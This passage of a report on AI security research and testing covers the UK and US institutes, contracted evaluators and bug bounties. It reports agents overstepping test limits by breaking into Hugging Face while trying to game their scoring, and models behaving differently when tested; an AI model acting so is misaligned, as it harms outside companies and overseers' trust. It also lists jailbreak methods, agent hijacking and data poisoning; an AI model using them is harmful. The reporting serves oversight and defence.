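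- **The AI Security Institute.** Alexandra Souly designed and ran most of the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments. Davies and Robert Kirk led the project, and Kirk led the writing. Gal was a senior adviser.

The idea seems to have come from the publicly funded side, and a researcher at Anthropic tested it on a scale that few academics could afford. Public money also paid for some of the computing, as the Pythia experiments ran on Baskerville, a supercomputer at the University of Birmingham.

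The partners described the danger somewhat differently in public, and Anthropic, which sells models, gave the more reassuring account. Vasilios Mavroudis and Hicks of the Turing Institute, quoted in The Independent, wrote that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into a developer's training data, and that the number of documents matters less. It also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. These claims are compatible, since writing an article is much easier than keeping it on Wikipedia until a developer collects it.

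### Companies founded by academics

Academics can also sell their expertise. Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded Gray Swan in 2023. They had studied attacks on AI for years, and that year they attracted attention with a jailbreak that added a string of random-looking characters to a prompt. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan now works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. It has raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million.

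Gray Swan runs the Arena, a site where about 15,000 people compete to break AI systems. One competitor, a 23-year-old security engineer, entered more than 1,000 challenges in just under a year and earned $10,000. The company uses the competitors' attacks to train two products: Shade, an agent that continuously attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Through the Arena, developers get far more attackers than a university laboratory could provide, and the founders get money and a supply of attacks on the newest models, which other academics may never see.

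The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer. Forbes doesn't suggest that he has done anything improper, but someone in his position has reasons to be careful about what they say about OpenAI's security. Readers of his academic work should know about these roles.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

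The British government has tried to organise such ties itself. On 25 November 2024, at a NATO conference on cyber defence, it announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). The first £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). The AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for the government, has had £360 million, more than forty times as much.

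LASR is a partnership of several organisations. Plexal, the east London innovation company that handles its relations with industry, lists the government partners as the Foreign Office, the science ministry, the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the body now called the AI Security Institute. The Alan Turing Institute does research in support of national security. Oxford studies AI security and supply chains, and Queen's University Belfast works with companies on security products that use AI.

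The government calls the funding model "catalytic", meaning it pays first and hopes companies will add their own money. Sims reported that LASR would also look for partners abroad, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

At Oxford, the money was to support a first group of ten doctoral students across the departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* also announced plans to investigate AI supply chains and how well countries are prepared for attacks. A doctoral place probably gives an academic more freedom than any other part of LASR, since it pays for several years of work on one subject.

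Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* says that start-ups in the first joint programme would get funding, mentoring, a secure place to test their products and a workspace in London. Cisco, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre also agreed to work on research and demonstration projects in the north-west of England. The partnership gives Cisco early contact with start-ups whose products it might use or buy.

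LASR has run three programmes for small British companies:

| Programme | When | Subject | Backers | Companies chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | Applications closed February 2025 | Testing early products against real security needs | LASR | Six, including Fendr and Fuzzy Labs |
| Agentic AI Security | August to October 2025 | Protecting AI agents, the data they retrieve and the systems they run on | Cisco and the government | LASR's programme page names none |
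| AI supply chain security | Call announced December 2025 | Checking where AI components come from and whether anyone has tampered with them | Cisco and the government | Mind Foundry, Secure Agentics and Tikos Technologies |

One of the companies, Fendr, monitors what staff type into language models to stop secret code leaking. Another, Tikos, looks inside models for vulnerabilities and signs of misuse. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* describes Mind Foundry as an Oxford spin-out, so LASR money has helped a company with university roots as well as academic research.

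LASR has published few results from this work. It says that Validate helped companies test their assumptions and build relationships, but gives no figures for how much safer any product became. It lists three broad areas on its research page: supply chains, agents and infrastructure. Doctoral research is slow, so a lack of results from the first students would not yet be a failure. However, in May 2026 LASR's home page still had Latin filler text in place of descriptions of doctoral places, and LASR has archived LASR Connect, its online community for the field.

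Some LASR research may appear without LASR's name on it. Several Turing Institute researchers worked on the poisoning study, and its acknowledgements mention the British government's support but not LASR, so counting it as one of LASR's results would be a guess. A list of the papers, students and tools that the £8.22 million has paid for would settle this, and much of it could be published without harming national security.

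### Security checks for university computing

VERITAS, an American project led by Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois, treats universities as AI users that need protection. The US National Science Foundation is giving it $896,000 over three years. Nikolich is concerned that a poisoned dataset or a model with a backdoor could produce a scientific result that looks plausible but is slightly wrong, which a virus scanner is unlikely to notice.

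Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* describes the project's three parts. Projects that receive large amounts of scientific computing time will test standard documents that record where a model or dataset came from, who changed it and what it is for. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications will try out a new job, AI assurance engineer. The engineer will examine unusual AI projects before they start, scanning model files for malicious behaviour, checking the software and looking at how much an agent may do without human approval. Finally, students will practise finding poisoned data and suspicious models.

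LASR is meant to produce new research and companies for national security. VERITAS mostly brings existing checks to places that don't use them yet, with about a tenth of the funding. VERITAS may be easier to judge, because a computing centre can count the projects it has examined and the problems it has found. So far it has published plans but no results.

### What think tanks do

Officials who write rules or spend public money rarely have time to read technical papers on attacks. Think tanks turn these papers into proposals, such as CSET's advice on how to disclose machine-learning vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists publishes short memos that propose specific actions to the US government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) treats AI mainly as a matter of defence and competition between states.

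Staff of security companies also help write such proposals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an agenda for the whole field, including specifications for high-quality red teaming, procedures for auditing AI companies, public-private partnerships to invest in security, and rules on what permissions AI agents may have when they interact. Its contributors include Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo of Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to developers and governments, and Everett Smith, a co-founder of Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies.

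People who test models for a living know what a good test requires, which is a sensible reason to include them. But they may overrate testing compared with measures they don't sell. An official who reads the agenda can allow for this because their interest is disclosed, but she would still need someone without a stake to tell her how much to allow for it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on a list of indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute then averages these into an overall grade. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and none got better than a C+.

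The index makes it easy to compare companies, and a poor grade can embarrass a company into publishing more. But it measures security only roughly, because it covers much more than resistance to attack and the panel relies largely on what companies disclose. A company with good but secret defences may therefore score badly. The institute's strong views on how companies should behave also influence its choice of indicators. The outside panel only partly limits this problem, since its members grade companies on the indicators the institute chose.

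### Whether money and access shape the research

Companies could influence academic work by choosing which subjects to fund, giving access only to researchers they trust, or asking to see papers before publication. Even if companies did none of this, academics might avoid some subjects for fear of losing a grant or a job.

There is direct evidence that sponsors influence the choice of topics. LASR (2025) said that the first topic of its programme on agents, securing the services through which agents find and identify one another, drew on Cisco's own Internet of Agents initiative. Cisco was paying for part of the programme, so its influence was open and unsurprising, and the topic is reasonable. But the example concerns start-ups, so it provides little evidence about whether a company would discourage academics from publishing an unwelcome result.

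A more serious worry is that academic work depends on access. An academic who studies frontier models from the inside needs permission from one of only a few developers. Public funding only partly solves the problem, because £8.22 million or 80 chips isn't enough to build a frontier model. Researchers can work on open models instead, as the Maryland team did with open-source engines, but they may learn less about the systems that most people use.

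Some researchers who take company money still criticise industry practice. Feffer and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether red teaming is a "Silver Bullet or Security Theater", an awkward question for companies that cite their red teams as proof of safety. Their funders included Amazon, Google Research, Cisco Research and the US National Science Foundation. With so many funders, no single company could have ended their work by withdrawing its share. A researcher with one large sponsor would be in a weaker position.

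In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The letter says these incidents can be seen as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". It asks developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default, and calls for an international body to which developers would have to report containment failures. Academics evidently feel able to criticise developers in public, but the letter doesn't name any company in its criticism, and signing with 419 others is less risky than individually publishing an attack on a sponsor's product.

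The poisoning study is more ambiguous. Anthropic helped to publish a result that made an attack on its own kind of product look easier, and government researchers led the project. But the finding applied to every developer, so it gave no rival an advantage. The existing models that the team attacked came from EleutherAI, Meta and OpenAI, not Anthropic. This may be because EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's Llama are free to download and OpenAI sold fine-tuning to the public. A joint paper that exposed a serious weakness in Claude alone would be a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to publish.

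All of this evidence comes from individual cases and published work. If a company had talked a researcher out of a project, or if she had dropped it for fear of losing access, there would be no paper to examine. A proper test would compare what academics with and without company funding choose to study and how critical their findings are, while allowing for the possibility that companies pick researchers who already agree with them. It would also require the contracts, because a clause that lets a company delay or veto a paper matters more than the size of the grant. Acknowledgements usually name the funder without giving these terms.

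## Testing by government institutes and contracted evaluators

Government institutes and contracted evaluators often get access that academics lack, including the chance to test a model before its release. But they can't insist on it, and what they learn and whom they may tell depend heavily on what the developer has agreed to.

Britain and the United States both set up institutes after governments became worried about advanced AI in 2023. According to The New York Times, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That November, he announced a British institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST said it planned to suggest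 safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute. The two institutes published the results of a joint test in December 2024, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, along with a technical report.

### A government test step by step

The most detailed public descriptions of this work come from the companies. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI was the US centre's name at the time, and AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

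Testing begins with a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's collaboration started as consultations and grew into a partnership in which both institutes could test its systems at various stages of development. OpenAI's work with the British institute on the risk of biological weapons began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The developer then gives the testers access, which can include much more than an early copy of the product. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. The testers could read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so the testers could attack one part at a time, and stopped its system from banning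 their accounts.

Anthropic gave testers models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Testers also saw the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each input, which showed them whether a change to a prompt had brought them closer to getting past the filters. In the Proof Pudding case, Proofpoint's email filter accidentally exposed its scores to attackers in the same way.

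Much of the attack work is automated. The New York Times watched four experts at the British institute try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts until it complied.

In July 2025, the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two new vulnerabilities in its ordinary software, but OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that takes control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

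The testers then report privately to the developer. The US centre reported the ChatGPT Agent attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with its testers during critical phases. An outside researcher who sends a report through a web form rarely gets that much attention.

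The companies described these flaws and repairs:

| Developer | What the government testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, usable together with agent hijacking | Fixed them within one business day |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring of biological requests | Improved the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
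| OpenAI | Product settings that let harmful material in or out without moderation | Changed the settings |
| Anthropic | False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the material, which bypassed the filters | Patched the weakness |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Anthropic | Harmful requests disguised with ciphers or swapped characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
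| Anthropic | Harmful text split into pieces that looked harmless | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| Anthropic | An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

The one-day repair is impressive, but the attack it fixed relied partly on conventional software bugs. Neither company says how long the other repairs took. Anthropic's restructuring probably took much longer, because the company had to redesign its safeguards to stop related attacks as well.

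After a repair, the testers attack the new version. The British institute and OpenAI repeated this cycle for months. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By that point, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. This is useful evidence of progress, but OpenAI gives no success rates before and after the changes.

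The improvement didn't guarantee that later models would be safe. In 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That test involved a different model and a different danger, so it doesn't show that the 2025 repairs failed. But the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that each new model needs the full cycle of testing and repair.

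The institutes left most of the last step, publication, to the companies. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and referred readers to the two companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did much the same two weeks later. Both statements support the companies' accounts in general terms, but neither lists findings or says what remained unfixed.

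Deep access also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that a real attacker would not have had the testers' tools, inside information or protection from bans, so some of the failures would have been much harder to find. This reduces the present risk, but the failures are still worth repairing because safeguards that work only while their design is secret could fail after a leak.

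### How the two institutes compare

The British institute is much larger. It had about 100 employees in May 2026, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its £360 million (about $480 million) of government money covers more than one year, so it can't be compared directly with the roughly $10 million that the US centre was due to receive in 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, compares annual budgets and puts the American one at about an eighth of the British.

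In October 2026, the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Eastern Eye reported that the money would support the institute's testing and research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists the £120 million, along with £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. By comparison, Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025.

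| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £360 million of backing, with £120 million more promised in October 2026 | About $10 million for 2026 |
| Leadership | An interim director, as of May 2026 | No permanent head; the head of NIST is acting director |
| Publication | Publishes research but keeps a lot of it private | Officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments |
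| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Pay helps with recruitment only to a limited extent. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay. The institute's links to industry also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, its co-founder and chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

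Developers evidently value the British testers. In April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In October, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

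But the institute has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that it does not learn how companies train and create their top models. The 2025 collaborations gave it a close view of safeguards, which are separate from training. The institute might find it hard to discover from a finished model that the training data had been poisoned in the way its own researchers have studied.

### The US centre's names and managers

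In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main job seemed more or less unchanged. It would still evaluate models, reach voluntary agreements with companies and develop guidance on security.

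In late September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). As a result, by 12 October the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far beyond human ability, but the new name doesn't mean that the centre tests only those systems.

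Changes in management have mattered more. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials believed the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months.

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. They also had it withdraw an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press found that the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

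By then the centre's staff had new managers, at least in practice. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press then reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

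Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that are awkward for the technology industry. Others think that a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money, which it needs. The Associated Press doesn't identify any altered findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change because the centre no longer publishes assessments. The informal arrangement makes this worse, since it is unclear who can order a change and who would be accountable for it.

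OpenAI has asked for the centre to have a bigger role. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and access. OpenAI also wants a single national regime to replace separate state laws, so testing is not its only concern. Still, it is harder to dismiss the centre as a burden on industry when a company that would have to undergo the tests wants the centre strengthened.

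NIST also runs the NIST AI Consortium, which began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Companies, universities and non-profits join it to help develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI systems, including methods for red teaming. It does not decide whether a model is safe to release. Its work could make test results easier to compare, because institutes that use different methods may give the same model very different scores.

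### The voluntary cyber tests of August 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate system for testing how well models can hack. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gives the main role to the security agencies. They develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators that need time to strengthen their defences. The government helps choose those partners.

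The 30 days therefore come before a model is released to selected partners, which may happen well before its public release. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The signed order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

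The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, while much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 measured how easily an attacker could get past a model's safeguards. A model's skill at hacking doesn't determine how easy it is to jailbreak. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't detect whether a model can help with biological weapons.

The administration completed the framework for the tests by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but didn't explain how the government would report results or which measures it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Companies were due to attend a briefing the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details.

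By September the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but his comments didn't reveal how the model performed.

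Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, but nobody can trust that opinion without knowing the criteria or the evaluators. Secrecy also invites suspicion that officials are favouring their friends or, when they restrict a model as they did with Claude Fable 5, punishing a company they dislike. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that Congress needs the framework's text because it is considering its own rules for frontier models.

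Smaller developers have a more practical complaint, which is that they haven't had equal access to the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that hasn't seen the terms can hardly judge whether to volunteer, while larger rivals that have seen them can start preparing.

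The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, which could be a problem when the whole window is 30 days.

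The government has good reason to keep some of the framework secret, because detailed test questions could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them, or deliberately badly. Those risks don't justify hiding the general criteria, the rules for choosing partners or the names of participating companies, none of which would help attackers. The government could publish these and keep the benchmark itself classified.

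### Who pays contracted evaluators and who sets the terms

Developers can also ask evaluators outside government to test their models. Some, such as Irregular, are companies that charge for their work. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. METR does get free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models, and it has acknowledged that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its staff also share a building with employees of AI companies, and some have close personal relationships with them. METR disclosed all this itself, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and says it has autonomy over its research methods.

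Developers usually have more power than evaluators to set the terms of testing, because they can choose another evaluator or none. The clearest evidence is how little time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. A voluntary standard called AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

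A short test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is biased towards reassuring results because an evaluator who finds nothing in four days may have run out of time. In the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, the testers first thought the vulnerabilities they had found were useless, and only further analysis showed otherwise.

Publication rights vary too. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, but much of what the public learns comes from the system card that a developer releases with a new model. The card may mention an outside test without explaining how it worked. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes transparency as "quite poor overall right now". AEF-1 helps because it includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how SecureBio's lost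 day became public. Even if an evaluator couldn't get better terms, readers can give less weight to a result produced under poor conditions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks only the law can correct the imbalance, by requiring outside evaluations and specifying how thorough they must be. Such requirements would make it harder for a developer to drop a demanding evaluator, but they wouldn't increase the number of qualified people. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before evaluating AI for the British government, argues that people with enough expertise will almost inevitably have come into contact with the companies.

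Better terms for evaluators wouldn't solve the scientific problems with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. An evaluator who checks only an agent's final result can miss serious mistakes along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious error in the process. A proper test has to examine every step, which takes more time, and evaluators are already short of it.

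### When tests reached real companies

The three Claude incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 came to light after a similar case at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Irregular was the contractor for some of the tests involved in these incidents.

These cases show how easily two organisations can each leave responsibility for a test environment to the other. The contractor may build the environment and know its settings best, while the developer knows what the model can do and may have removed safeguards to measure its full abilities. Each can reasonably expect the other to have checked that the model can't reach anything real. Anthropic's security drive showed that a developer can easily neglect tests that other companies run.

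A contract between a developer and an outside evaluator can settle which of them pays for the damage if a model enters another company's systems during a test, but it can't bind that company, which never agreed to take part. The developer should therefore keep final responsibility, because it decides whether to hand over the model and can refuse until it has proof that the test environment is isolated. The evaluator should have to provide that proof, monitor the test and be able to stop it. Both should know in advance who will warn any outsider affected. Government institutes need similar rules, since they too receive models without the usual safeguards.

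Criminal law is a poor substitute for such rules. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, but it doesn't specify how to treat a test that goes wrong.

Outside investigators have begun to examine these incidents. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Redwood Research published a report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

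If METR is right that the agents were preoccupied with their score, changing how developers train and score models may help, in addition to stronger isolation. Mallen told NPR more generally that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. These judgements rest on what agents wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reveal why it acted. They also depend on records that only the developer can supply.

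METR's involvement also raises the question of whether an evaluator should investigate a company it depends on for future access. METR probably had more relevant skill than almost any other candidate, and it is open about its ties. But an investigator who might have to blame a developer or another evaluator would be in a stronger position with guaranteed funding and a legal right to the records.

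### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

After these incidents, the companies promised closer outside scrutiny. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company as embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Altman has said OpenAI is interested in a similar arrangement. An embedded evaluator could see how a company makes decisions throughout development, and would rely much less on a few days' access before a launch.

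Accenture is a debatable choice because it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. Giving Accenture's evaluators employee-like access may be worth the risk if they can report serious problems to someone outside Anthropic. If they can report only to Anthropic's managers, they are closer to another in-house team.

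On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". The companies pledged to monitor their models during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure management fixes any shortcomings.

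On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

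An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. The auditors' value will depend on whether they can commission or repeat tests that attack a model to see whether its safeguards hold, and on what happens when they find a problem. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors and the reports go to their boards. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

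## How outside researchers report a flaw to a developer

Most people who find a flaw in an AI product have no contract with the developer and only a customer's access, so they depend on the reporting channels the developer has published. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Some developers now pay for such findings, but what a researcher can report, earn and publish still depends heavily on the type of flaw.

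### Reporting a data leak

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web request to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, sometimes returns part of another customer's conversation. This is a conventional security bug, so it belongs in Anthropic's public bug bounty on HackerOne. Under the policy that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, her report would go through these steps:

1. She finds the channel. Anthropic used to run a separate unpaid disclosure programme, but Anthropic has closed it to new reports and sends everyone to the bounty.
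2. She checks the scope. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes denial-of-service attacks, phishing, account takeovers and anything about the content of a model's answers, including jailbreaks.
3. She tests no more than she needs to prove that the bug is real. She may not keep other people's data, and if she sees some by accident, she has to mention it in her report.
4. She submits a working demonstration and steps that Anthropic's staff can repeat. Anthropic may reject theoretical reports that a scanner or a language model has produced.
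5. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and decides, at its sole discretion, whether a vulnerability exists. If someone else has already sent a reproducible report of the same bug, she gets nothing.
6. Anthropic repairs the bug "to the extent feasible" and makes its best efforts to keep her informed. It sets itself no deadline.
7. Anthropic pays her. Several bugs with the same underlying cause earn one bounty, and a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100.
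8. She waits for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about the bug.

Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But its policy sets no deadline for Anthropic's confirmation, so a slow repair could delay publication until the repair is finished. Project Zero's researchers had this problem with software vendors before they adopted their 90-day deadline. Anthropic does promise never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar vulnerability to another company.

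### Reporting a prompt injection

A prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the researcher also has to measure how often it works. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The program accepts a prompt injection if an attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information at least 50% of the time.

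This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it seems high. An attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people would be happy with a 10% success rate. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that the US government's testers reported in 2025 worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case. The software bugs it used, however, could have been reported to OpenAI's separate security bounty.

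The researcher doesn't have to classify the flaw exactly right, because OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports and can move them from one programme to the other.

### Reporting a jailbreak

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's ordinary bounty both exclude jailbreaks. To be paid for a jailbreak, a researcher usually has to apply to a private programme, sign an NDA and attack the safeguards the company wants to test.

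Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) look for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with its protective filters. It pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers, according to an internal rubric.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, a participant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biological questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026).

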